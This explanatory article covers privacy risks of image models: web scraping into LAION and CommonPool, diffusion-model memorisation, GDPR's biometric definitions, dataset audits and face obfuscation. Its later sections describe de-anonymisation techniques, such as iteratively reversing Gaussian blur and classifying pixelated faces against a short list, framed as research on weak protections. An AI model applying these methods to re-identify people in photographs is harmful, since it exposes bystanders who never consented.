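# Privacy risks of image models: identifiable faces, memorised photographs and the regulation of facial recognition

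## How image systems come to expose people

Image models are computer systems that learn from large collections of pictures, many of which show people. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, makes new pictures from a written request. A face recognition system measures how similar two faces are to decide whether they belong to the same person. A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and responds in text, which lets a chat assistant answer questions about a photograph.

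Image systems threaten privacy in several ways. A person's photograph may be in a training set, the collection of images from which a model learns, and a generator may later produce a near copy of it. Anyone with a recognition tool or a capable chat assistant may also be able to identify a stranger by their face.

### From a holiday photograph to a model

Suppose a man photographs his sister on the harbour wall at Whitby, with a woman neither of them knows sitting behind her. He posts the picture on his travel blog with the alt text "My sister at Whitby harbour, August 2019". Alt text is a short description in a page's code that screen readers speak aloud and browsers show when an image fails to load.

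Some weeks later a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, reaches the blog. The most important archive of such copies here belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose October 2026 crawl alone covers 2.16 billion pages. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned such archives into training material for LAION, a German non-profit. They searched the archived code for images with alt text, which gave them an address and a caption for each picture. They then fetched the pictures, discarded any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image, and scored how well each caption fitted its picture. Removing the poor fits cut around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion.

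LAION published a table in which each row holds an identifier, the address of an image, its caption, its height and width, the caption score, and automatic scores for sexual content and watermarks. The table contains no pictures, so a developer who wants to train on them runs a script that downloads whatever is now at each address, including the man's blog. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the same path for DataComp CommonPool, a later table of 12.8 billion rows built from the same archive. If the man deletes his post, later downloads will miss the picture, but its row and caption stay in the table and earlier downloaders keep their copies.

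According to Hong and colleagues, the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed that they had trained on parts of LAION-5B. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and reissued it in August 2024 without the links to the detected material. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the LAION family as the most common of the open web-scale datasets. A user types a request and sees only the image the model generates.

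Companies that run photo-sharing services can train image models on pictures they already hold. According to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), the company trained its generative features on public Instagram and Facebook posts, including photographs, but not private ones.

Hong and colleagues distinguish the person pictured from the uploader, the copyright holder and the site host. The man who took and posted the picture can delete it or assert copyright, and the company that hosts his blog can ask crawler operators not to collect its pages. The woman with the chips, who only appears in the picture, would first have to find out that it exists. Even a formal objection may not help her, because Meta warned in its 2025 objection form that it might still process information about people who object, or who do not use its products at all, if they appear in an image that somebody else shares publicly.

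### Embeddings and face templates

LAION's caption score comes from comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture or a text, and the network that produces it gives similar items similar lists. LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures to place a picture and a fitting caption close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity:

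$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded every English pair that scored below 0.28.

A face template is an embedding of a face. Developers typically train the network that produces it on several photographs of each of many people, so that two pictures of the same woman, years apart and in different light, produce similar embeddings, while pictures of two different women produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system less likely to match strangers but more likely to miss genuine matches. A threshold is meaningful only for the model it was chosen for. LAION's threshold of 0.28, for example, applies to the similarity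 between a picture and a sentence, so it is no guide to a sensible threshold for faces.

Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as a passport gate does. Identification compares a face with every face in a database, so the same error rate produces many more false matches. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, an impostor at the passport gate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. When the same system searches for the Whitby woman's face in a database of ten million people, it will return about ten strangers, whether or not the database includes her.

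### How a diffusion model learns

The image generators that matter most for what follows are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe. The training program takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws a random number for every pixel value (the noise, $\epsilon$), and mixes the two:

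$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. With the settings in the paper, the mixture at step 500 is 0.28 times the photograph plus 0.96 times the noise. By step 1,000 the photograph's factor is below 0.01, and a viewer would see only static.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and it outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared gap between the true noise and the guess, averaged over photographs, steps and draws of noise:

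$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right]$$

After each guess, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It guesses all the noise added to the clean photograph so far, not just the noise from the latest step, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

Nothing in this formula mentions copying a photograph. But anyone who knows the mixture and the noise can subtract one from the other and recover the picture, so every guess at the noise implies a guess $\hat{x}_0$ at the photograph. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) restates the loss in those terms, and a line of algebra gives

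$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2$$

An image model's training score depends only on how well it reconstructs its training photographs from damaged versions. The model does this mostly by learning what harbours, faces and daylight look like in general, but it memorises some of the photographs.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until a clean picture remains. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network also receives an embedding of text, which is the caption during training and the user's request in use. A name in a caption can therefore become a way to retrieve the face in the captioned picture.

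### Who is harmed, and how

A training set can expose people before anyone trains a model on it, because anyone who downloads it can look through it. LAION offered a search tool for LAION-5B, partly so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that the tool worked equally well for gathering information about someone else. The people harmed are those in the pictures and anyone named in a caption. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION's set also includes medical images of patients that someone had released by accident.

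Memorisation, a model's ability to produce a near copy of a particular training image, is a narrower route to exposure. Deleting the data set does not prevent it, because the trained model can still produce the picture. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports more than a hundred such copies recovered from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. The person pictured loses control over where the image goes, and the copyright holder, if that is someone else, has a separate complaint.

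An image model can produce a recognisable likeness of a person without copying a training photograph. When the same researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable image of him that matched no particular training picture. A test for copied photographs will miss such images, and the researchers' definition does not count them as memorisation, though they accept that the images could still harm the privacy of the person shown.

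Image systems can identify people even if no developer trained on their photographs. A face recognition system needs a stored template linked to the person's name, perhaps made from a picture that a friend posted. A vision-language model may not need a template if it can read a name badge or work from a shop sign and a caption. The person harmed is the one in the user's picture and, if the system makes a mistake, also the person it wrongly names.

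### When a photograph becomes biometric data

European law distinguishes an ordinary photograph from the template that a recognition system makes from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Whitby photograph meets that definition if someone could reasonably work out who the woman is from her face or from the caption, date and place. The blog being public does not change this under the GDPR, although California and Oregon exempt some "publicly available" information from their privacy laws, as Hong and colleagues explain.

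Biometric data is a smaller category. It covers personal data that results from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits and that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Under the regulation's preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that makes such identification possible. The picture on the blog is therefore personal data but not biometric data, even when a program draws a box around the woman's face to blur it. Once a program turns the face into a template for matching, the template is biometric data, and stricter rules apply to anyone who uses it to identify her.

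Discussions of training sets often overlook this distinction. Hong and colleagues at one point call every face image in CommonPool biometric data, which is broader than the definition, but elsewhere in the paper they reserve the term for faces used for recognition.

Meta's *AI Disclosures* describes a feature that turns a user's own pictures into an embedding (a list of numbers), generates lookalike images from it, and deletes the embedding within seconds. Meta states that this is not facial recognition and that the embedding cannot identify the user. That may well be right, but an embedding with enough information to draw a recognisable face might also have enough to match one, even if the feature was not built to do so. Finding out would require testing whether the embedding can be used to match faces.

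### Whether publication ends the claim to privacy

The woman at Whitby was sitting in plain view, and anyone with a browser could open the photograph of her. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) gave the best-known account of why the woman might still have a privacy complaint. In her theory, privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit the setting it came from, so surveillance can violate it even in public places. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who properly tells a doctor about their physical condition but not about their salary.

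Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). When a man posts a photograph of a stranger on his blog, he is the sender, and the recipients are his readers, who glance at it and move on. If the photograph is added to a training set, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the sender is a crawler's operator, the recipient is any developer in the world, and the terms are to copy everything and keep it. On Nissenbaum's account, those changes need justifying, and the fact that the page was public does not justify them.

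A related legal idea, practical obscurity, is that people have some real protection when open information about them is scattered and hard to find. Hong and colleagues report the argument that scrapers destroy this protection by gathering the information in one place. Face search goes further. Before it existed, nobody could have found the Whitby picture by looking for her, because her name did not appear near it.

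Others, including many scrapers, hold that publishing something ends any claim to privacy in it. They argue that anyone may lawfully look at an open web page, remember it and describe it to others, so no secret remains to protect. A rule that every reuse must respect the original setting would, in their view, also restrict search engines, archives, historians and reporters. People who want a smaller audience can choose a private setting, and everybody can follow a rule based on that choice, whereas the norms of a "context" are vague and open to dispute. Meta applies such a rule when it trains on public posts and leaves out private ones. Even researchers who worry about privacy use the argument to some extent. Nasr and colleagues defend their study on the ground that everything it exposed was already online, but they concede that some of what is online was never intended to be, and they print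 only pictures of public figures.

The argument works best for someone who posted a picture of herself and understood who could see it, and badly for a bystander, because somebody else chose the privacy setting. It also assumes that gathering public pictures adds nothing to them. Face search is a counterexample, because it turns thousands of unlabelled pictures into an index that returns every picture of one woman. Contextual integrity has problems too, because the norms for such a new practice are unsettled and people may come to expect whatever companies habitually do.

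One test of those expectations came in July 2026, when Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. Account holders received no notice and had to opt out (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA demanded consent in advance. Meta said in a statement that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content (AdNews, *Meta muzzles Muse*, 2026). It withdrew the feature on 10 July, within days of the launch (Lindsay, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*, 2026). The episode suggests that many people do not regard a public account as permission for every use of their likeness. The evidence is mixed,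 because CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which told its members to opt out, represent people who earn money from their likenesses. Both sides were also arguing about which choice to offer the account holder, who is not always the person in the picture.

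## Checking a training set for personal images

People cannot object to their pictures being in a training set unless somebody discovers them there. Modern training sets are too large for anyone to look through in full. At one picture a second, a reviewer working without stopping would need about 400 years to get through the 12.8 billion rows of DataComp CommonPool. Auditors therefore examine a random sample and use software to pick out the pictures a person should look at.

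### The steps of an audit

An auditor first decides what counts as a personal image. A picture of a passport might show a real traveller's document, a government specimen or a film prop, and the total depends heavily on which of these are counted. The auditor then draws rows from the training set's table at random, with equal probability, and downloads the pictures. Taking the first million rows instead could give pictures from only a few large websites.

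Next, a face detector marks the regions of each picture that look like faces, and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts any lettering into text. A third program searches that text and the caption for names, addresses and card numbers. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, does this using fixed patterns, such as the layout of a card number, and a language model that recognises names. To find documents, the auditor can search for words such as "passport" or train a classifier on example pictures.

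A detector's precision is the share of its hits that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real items that it finds. Checking the hits by hand fixes poor precision by removing the false ones, but it does not improve recall, because the reviewer never sees the pictures the detector missed.

### From a count to an estimate

Suppose an auditor samples 12.8 million rows, or 0.1% of CommonPool, and confirms 50 passports by hand. Each sampled row represents 1,000 rows in CommonPool, so the best estimate of the total is 50,000 passports.

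Another random sample would have given a different count, perhaps 44 or 57. Counts of rare items scattered among millions of rows follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 7. The 95% interval contains every average reasonably compatible with a count of 50. It runs from 37.1 passports per sample, which would produce a count of 50 or more only 2.5% of the time, to 65.9, which would produce 50 or fewer equally rarely. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a range of roughly 37,000 to 66,000 passports.

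Halving the relative width of the range takes about four times as many rows. The table may contain passports even if a sample has none. If the average were three per sample, one sample in twenty would contain none, so the full table could hold up to about 3,000.

All of this covers only the luck of the draw. If the detector misses passports, the true figure is higher:

$$\hat N = \frac{k}{f\,r}$$

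Here $k$ is the number of confirmed finds, $f$ is the fraction of the table sampled and $r$ is the detector's recall. With 50 finds, a 0.1% sample and a recall of 60%, the estimate rises from 50,000 to about 83,000, and the interval becomes 62,000 to 110,000. The recall figure is also uncertain. If the 60% comes from a test in which the detector found 24 of 40 known passports, allowing for the small size of that test widens the interval to about 57,000 to 121,000.

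Recall is hard to measure for anything rare. If one picture in 256,000 shows a passport, a reviewer checking unflagged pictures at random would have to look through about a quarter of a million to find one. Auditors can add known passports to the sample and see how many the detector catches, although a clean test picture may be easier to detect than a crooked phone snapshot. They can also run a second detector and count what the first one missed, but that count leaves out anything both detectors missed.

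The estimate of 50,000 is a number of rows, and the same passport may appear in several of them. A 0.1% sample will rarely include two copies of the same passport, so 50 different passports in the sample could come from a table with far fewer than 50,000 different passports. To count people, an auditor has to search the whole table for copies of the sampled passports.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of this kind, using the "small" version of CommonPool offered by its makers. This version contains 12.8 million rows drawn at random, or 0.1% of the whole. The researchers downloaded it in April 2025 with the makers' script and default settings, as an ordinary developer would. About 21.4% of the image addresses no longer returned a picture.

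The researchers first compared OCR programs, because web pictures are much messier than the scanned pages for which most OCR software was designed. On 100 random pictures that they had transcribed by hand, the best program, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words, while Tesseract, a widely used alternative, recovered 18%. They then ran Presidio over the captions and the recovered text. It flagged names in the text of 3.3 million pictures and government identity numbers in 2,800, but many of the hits were wrong, and some were random strings of digits. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to select pictures for inspection, and counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

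The confirmed finds included credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, US driving licences, social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, most of them belonging to celebrities. Hong and colleagues do not estimate the total number of these identity documents. They present the finds as proof that the data set contains such documents, which is enough to raise legal questions. They traced one social security number, in a military document, to a social media account in the holder's name. The address in CommonPool pointed to a copy on a different image-hosting site, so the holder could have deleted the original post without removing the picture from the data set.

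For job applications the researchers did produce a total. They searched the recovered text for words such as "resume", "cv" and "cover letter", and left out pictures containing filler such as "sample text". They then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search words | 3,770 |
| Still downloadable | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched to a real person online | 168 |

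In the last stage, they looked for a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article with the same name that matched the document on at least three details, such as a middle name, job title or graduation year.

Scaling 168 up by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 142,000 to 194,000, which reflects counting error alone. The latest version widens the interval to 136,000 to 200,000, using a Bonferroni correction so that the intervals for the paper's several estimates hold simultaneously. The headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of this wider interval.

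The real number is probably higher. The last stage excluded anyone without a public profile, and if all 805 plausible documents belonged to real people, the total would be about 805,000. The search words were in English, and many résumés do not contain the word "résumé". If PaddleOCR missed the search words as often as it missed words in the 100-picture test, the central figure would rise from 168,000 to about 246,000, although a typed résumé is probably easier to read than the average web picture. A separate search of the captions found around 14,000 more candidates in the sample, too many for the team to check.

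Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address, and 11 of those addresses were explicitly residential. Some documents disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or a passport or driving licence number. Others contained information about people other than the applicant, including referees, an applicant's father, and children whose dates of birth were listed. Many of the pictures came from the image servers of Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare rather than the applicants' own pages. Most of the pages that the researchers could date were from before 2022, so those applicants had posted their documents before image generators were in common use.

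Other parts of the rows also revealed personal information. The researchers confirmed 142 rows that linked a full name to a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. One caption gave the full name and illness of a child pictured unconscious in a hospital bed. Cameras also record the date, the device and sometimes the place in hidden Exif tags in the image file, and CommonPool's download script extracts and saves these tags. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had location tags, and in a check of 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, which implies around 29 million such pictures in the full table. Roughly 6% of the pictures with coordinates also had a full name in their tags.

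### Ultrasound scans in LAION-400M

In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched all of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million English image-text pairs, for pregnancy ultrasound scans. Parents often share these scans with friends, and a scan may have the mother's name, the hospital and the date printed on it.

The researchers could search all 400 million pictures because CLIP embeddings for them already existed, and comparing these lists of numbers takes far less computation than examining the pictures. They first tried ranking pictures by their similarity to phrases about prenatal scans. On a test set of 990 pictures, that method was right only 83% of the time, because CLIP also places pictures of babies and pregnant women close to ultrasound scans. A classifier trained on several thousand example pictures was right 97% of the time, and it flagged 1,364 pictures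 in LAION-400M. Copy-detection software reduced these to 1,045, and inspection by hand left 833 unique scans.

The team checked for scans the classifier had missed by taking a million pictures from the data set and inspecting 1,872 that the classifier had narrowly rejected. None was a pregnancy scan. This is limited reassurance, because finding none in a million is compatible with a rate of up to about three per million. Over the whole data set, that rate would mean 1,200 missed scans, nearly as many as the classifier flagged.

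The team then used OCR and Presidio to look for names, places, dates and phone numbers in the 833 scans. The software flagged at least one such detail in 191 scans (22.9%) and all four kinds in 18. Baby shower invitations were a particular problem because they tend to include a name, address, date and phone number.

What makes this audit especially useful is that two of the researchers read 200 of the pictures themselves and measured the software's errors. Multiplying each count by the precision removes the false hits, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed ones. Lohanimit and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their figures allow it:

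| Detail | Reported by the software | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 | about 400 |
| Place | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | about 90 |
| Date or time | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 | about 350 |
| Phone number | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | about 25 |

The corrected figures are rough because they depend on only 200 pictures. Still, the software appears to have missed nearly two names in three and overstated the number of places and phone numbers. Part of the problem may be Tesseract, which did badly in Hong and colleagues' comparison. The ultrasound team tried to compensate by enlarging small pictures, rotating tilted ones and having a vision-language model correct the recovered text. A developer who used the same tools to remove names from a training set would miss most of them.

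### Earlier discoveries

Before the large audits, most discoveries of personal images in training sets came from journalists, campaigners and people who happened to find their own pictures. In *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, Harvey (2022) traces the practice of collecting faces online to researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who gathered news photographs from Yahoo between 2002 and 2004. Their collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, became a standard test for face recognition, although the people in it had not signed consent forms.

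Later collections drew on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where some users attach Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture on stated conditions. In 2014 a group that included Yahoo researchers published YFCC100M, a list of about 100 million Flickr items under these licences. Other researchers used it to build MegaFace, a set of several million face pictures for a recognition contest, and IBM used it for its Diversity in Faces set. The Canadian filmmaker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon photographs in both. A Creative Commons licence gives the photographer's permission under copyright, and the person in the photograph may not know the licence exists.

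By 2022 neither MegaFace nor IBM's set was available from its maker. But Harvey found that copies of withdrawn face sets soon appeared on file-sharing networks and the code-hosting site GitHub. DiveFace, a smaller set taken from MegaFace, was still available.

The LAION-5B data set contained patients' medical photographs. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,008 web addresses in it that led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material, according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B, a relaunch of the popular dataset*. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, later found photographs of identifiable children in the data set.

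Auditors can check for abuse material by comparing hashes, short codes computed from image files, with lists kept by organisations authorised to handle such images, since viewing or keeping the images is a crime in many countries. LAION (2024) did this with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. It also acted on recommendations from Human Rights Watch, according to Global Village Space's *LAION Releases Re-LAION-5B Dataset Thoroughly Cleaned of Illegal Content for AI Training*. LAION removed 2,236 links before reissuing the data set as Re-LAION-5B, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is more than twice the number first reported.

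LAION carefully described the new set as cleaned of "known links to suspected" abuse material. Matching hashes finds only images that somebody has already identified and listed, so it would miss an unlisted abuse image. It was also never meant to find ordinary photographs, such as one of a child at a birthday party.

### Why releasing addresses changes little

After the Stanford findings, LAION pointed out that its data sets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". This distinction matters somewhat, because if an owner deletes a picture from the web, people who later download images from the links will not get it.

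For the woman at Whitby, however, the difference matters little in practice, because the list exists so that people can fetch the pictures. Hong and colleagues report more than two million downloads of CommonPool. YFCC100M was only a 12.5-gigabyte text file of web addresses and details such as tags and locations, yet people used it to build several collections of face images.

Deleting or blocking a picture online does little once CommonPool has listed it. Every address in the table returned a picture when CommonPool's makers compiled it in March 2023. By April 2025, 2.7 million of the 12.8 million addresses in the sample no longer did. Some of those pages had disappeared, but in 19% of the failures the website refused access, and a few of the refused pictures still opened in an ordinary browser. The sites' owners had apparently blocked the download script. Anyone who had run the script earlier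 already had the pictures, and the captions, including any names, were still in the table for everyone to read.

Dead links also limit what an audit can show. An auditor in 2025 can check only the pictures still online, and so misses some that a model trained in 2023 learned from. A link can also return a different picture if the site's owner has replaced the file.

### From presence in a data set to reproduction by a model

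An audit can establish that a passport is in a training table, but not whether a model can reproduce it.

A developer may have trained on only part of the table, or filtered out pictures with a lot of text. The picture's address may have been dead on the day of the download, or the download script may have blurred the face, as CommonPool's does by default, though it misses many faces. Even if a model trained on the picture, it may have learned only what passports generally look like. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports only about a hundred recovered images, out of hundreds of millions in the models' training sets. The search could not have found every memorised image, but nothing in the results suggests that an attacker could recover a typical training picture.

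The Stanford researchers recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Cleaning the data set had no effect on existing models. For abuse material, there is a case for withdrawing a model without first proving that it can reproduce a particular image, since the harm would be severe and the model may also have learned to produce new images of the same kind. The case is harder to make for a résumé or a holiday photograph, where a developer will reasonably ask for such proof.

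An individual can learn even less from a clean sample. A 0.1% sample leaves out any particular row 999 times in 1,000, so an audit could estimate how many seaside photographs of strangers a data set contains without establishing whether the photograph of the woman at Whitby is among them. She would need a search of the full table by address, caption or similarity to a picture of her. A similarity search would require giving the searcher a photograph of her face.

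## Hiding faces in photographs

The maker of a training set can rarely ask the people in it for permission, but can hide their faces before releasing the pictures or training on them. Researchers call this face obfuscation. First, a detector draws a box around each face. The maker then chooses a treatment, such as blurring, and a program applies it inside the boxes. Somebody then has to test whether a person or a program can still recognise the people pictured.

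### Finding the faces

The makers of CommonPool chose SCRFD, a free face detector. In *DataComp* (2023), they compare it with Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, on 3,293 pictures from the data set. Hong and colleagues repeat the results in their audit:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 75.87% | 90.53% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 86.09% | 93.75% |

CommonPool's creators argued that recall matters more than precision when detecting faces to blur. A missed face stays visible, while blurring a patch of wall by mistake harms nobody's privacy.

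A detector with a recall of 90.53% is more likely to miss at least one face when a photograph shows many people, as a street scene may. If the detector has the same chance of finding each face and its misses are independent, it finds all $n$ faces with probability $0.9053^n$. That is about 61% for five faces and 37% for ten.

In practice, misses are not independent, because faces in the same picture share light, distance and camera. Suppose a detector finds 98% of faces in bright, close pictures and 83% in dim, distant ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Its average recall is about 90.5%. In pictures with ten faces, it finds all ten in 82% of the bright scenes but only 16% of the dim ones, or 49% overall. Assuming independence at the average recall would give 37%, which is too low for the average scene and far too high for a dim one.

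Face detectors also miss some people more often than others, so a detector that misses someone's face in one photograph is likely to miss it in another. Hong and colleagues found that the faces SCRFD missed were on average smaller, darker and younger than those it detected, although they relied on software to estimate age. *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection* (2021) reports that recall on photographs of people with distinctive appearances ranged from 52% for the weakest detector to 97% for Rekognition.

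To estimate how many faces SCRFD missed in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to 12.8 billion rows, this gives about 109 million pictures with missed faces (95% interval: 100 to 119 million). Most of the missed faces were tiny, with boxes smaller than 400 square pixels (for example, 20 by 20), but many others were of high quality. Of the 854 pictures, 52 also revealed a name and 48 showed a child.

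The true number of exposed faces is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed. It also leaves out about 1,500 pictures in the sample where SCRFD found at least one face but fewer than Rekognition did.

Human checkers can catch some of the faces a detector misses. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) ran Rekognition over 1.4 million pictures and paid crowd workers to correct the boxes. In 20 categories chosen for their difficulty, the corrections reduced missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 pictures. A cheaper option is to discard every picture that seems to contain a face. *Multimodal C4* (2023), a collection of web pages with their images, did this for one version of its data and lost about a third of the pictures. A manual check of 912 of the remaining pictures found a mostly unobscured face in 23 (2.5%), though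 about half of these faces were very small or blurred by motion.

Detecting faces protects people only if the users of a data set then hide them. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but users can switch this off. The table also gives the coordinates of every detected face next to the picture's address. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use these coordinates, which were meant to protect privacy, to cut out the faces.

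### Blurring, pixelation and solid masks

A solid mask replaces every pixel in the box around the face with one fixed colour. Pixelation divides the box into blocks and fills each with its average colour. Gaussian blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which looks much better but spreads the information across nearby pixels instead of deleting it.

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, express the difference mathematically. Let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the ranges of photographs that two people might appear in, and let $D$ be the Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily an observer could tell the two ranges apart. For a treatment $M$:

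- **Solid mask:** $D(M(P_a), M(P_b)) = 0$
- **Pixelation:** $D(M(P_a), M(P_b)) \le D(P_a, P_b)$
- **Exact Gaussian blur:** $D(M(P_a), M(P_b)) = D(P_a, P_b)$

The last line holds because an exact blur never turns two different pictures into the same blurred picture, so in principle an attacker can reverse it. Real software rounds its results, which loses some information. To measure this loss, the researchers built an attack that starts with random noise as its first guess. The attack blurs the guess with the same code, compares the result with the published blurred picture, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times.

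The researchers illustrated the attack on faces, but they thought it unethical to measure how well it identified real people. They measured it on digits and car number plates instead. An automatic reader got this share of number plate characters right:

| Treatment | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 35% | 88% |
| Heavier blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% | 24.6% |

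The reader scored 22% even when the whole plate was a single colour, so the attack gained nothing against pixelation. These percentages cannot be converted into a share of people recognised, because a face is not a string of characters. The attacker also needs to know the exact blurring code and which region it was applied to, but makers of data sets sometimes publish their code, and CommonPool's makers published the regions too.

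Pixelation is weaker against an attacker with a short list of possible answers, such as an employer who wants to know which of five staff members attended a protest, than against a stranger searching among millions of faces. An attacker with a short list can pixelate examples of each answer and train a classifier to tell them apart. On handwritten digits, such a classifier was right 84% of the time with 4 × 4 blocks, 51% with 2 × 2 and 22% with one block. On photographs of house numbers, which vary more, the figures were 55%, 24% and 20%. Adding random noise to the blocks made little difference at the level tested.

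### Averaged and synthetic faces

In 2005 Elaine Newton, Latanya Sweeney and Bradley Malin published a method, now known as k-same, that has a mathematical guarantee. It sorts faces into groups of at least $k$ similar ones and replaces each face with its group's average. Since at least $k$ people then share one face, a recogniser given only that face cannot tell them apart, and on average it identifies the right person at most $1/k$ of the time, or 20% when $k = 5$.

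The guarantee depends on each person appearing only once in the collection. Suppose the woman at Whitby appears in two photographs, and the program averages her face with those of four people in one and four different people in the other. An attacker who can tell from her coat that both pictures show the same woman, and who works out which faces went into each average, can identify her as the only person in both groups. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that k-same leaves visible flaws in the pictures. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists a later version that uses a generator to provide the same kind of anonymity.

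Most recent methods use a generator to replace the face with a synthetic one, usually keeping features such as the pose and expression. The result looks natural and can still be used to study where people look or how they feel. These methods have no guarantee like that of k-same, because the generator works from the original face and may carry some of it over. *HYDRO* (2026) describes the risk that a synthetic face keeps identifiable traces, which an attacker's model can use to reconstruct the original. Some methods are deliberately reversible so that an authorised person can recover the face later, but anyone else who obtains the means of reversal can also recover it.

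### Tests against current recognisers

A useful test runs treated faces through several up-to-date recognisers. The tester sets a fixed false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that a recogniser wrongly matches, and counts how many treated faces still match the right person.

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports results for three face recognisers on the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, meaning that 0.1% of pairs of strangers were wrongly matched, the recognisers matched between 91% and 99.6% of untreated faces. After three earlier methods replaced the faces with synthetic ones, the recognisers matched between 0.1% and 1.7%, close to the rate for strangers.

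Wei and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 12 methods on almost 100,000 pictures of 2,069 people, using three modern recognisers, also set to a false accept rate of 0.1%. Three methods hid 93% to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none.

One synthetic method, G²Face, appears in both studies. Recognisers matched at most about 1% of its faces in the 2025 test and at least 73% in the 2026 test. Wei and colleagues compared each treated face with the photograph it came from, which is easier to match than another picture of the same person. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Until someone explains the difference, developers would be unwise to rely on the published score of any such method without testing it on their own pictures.

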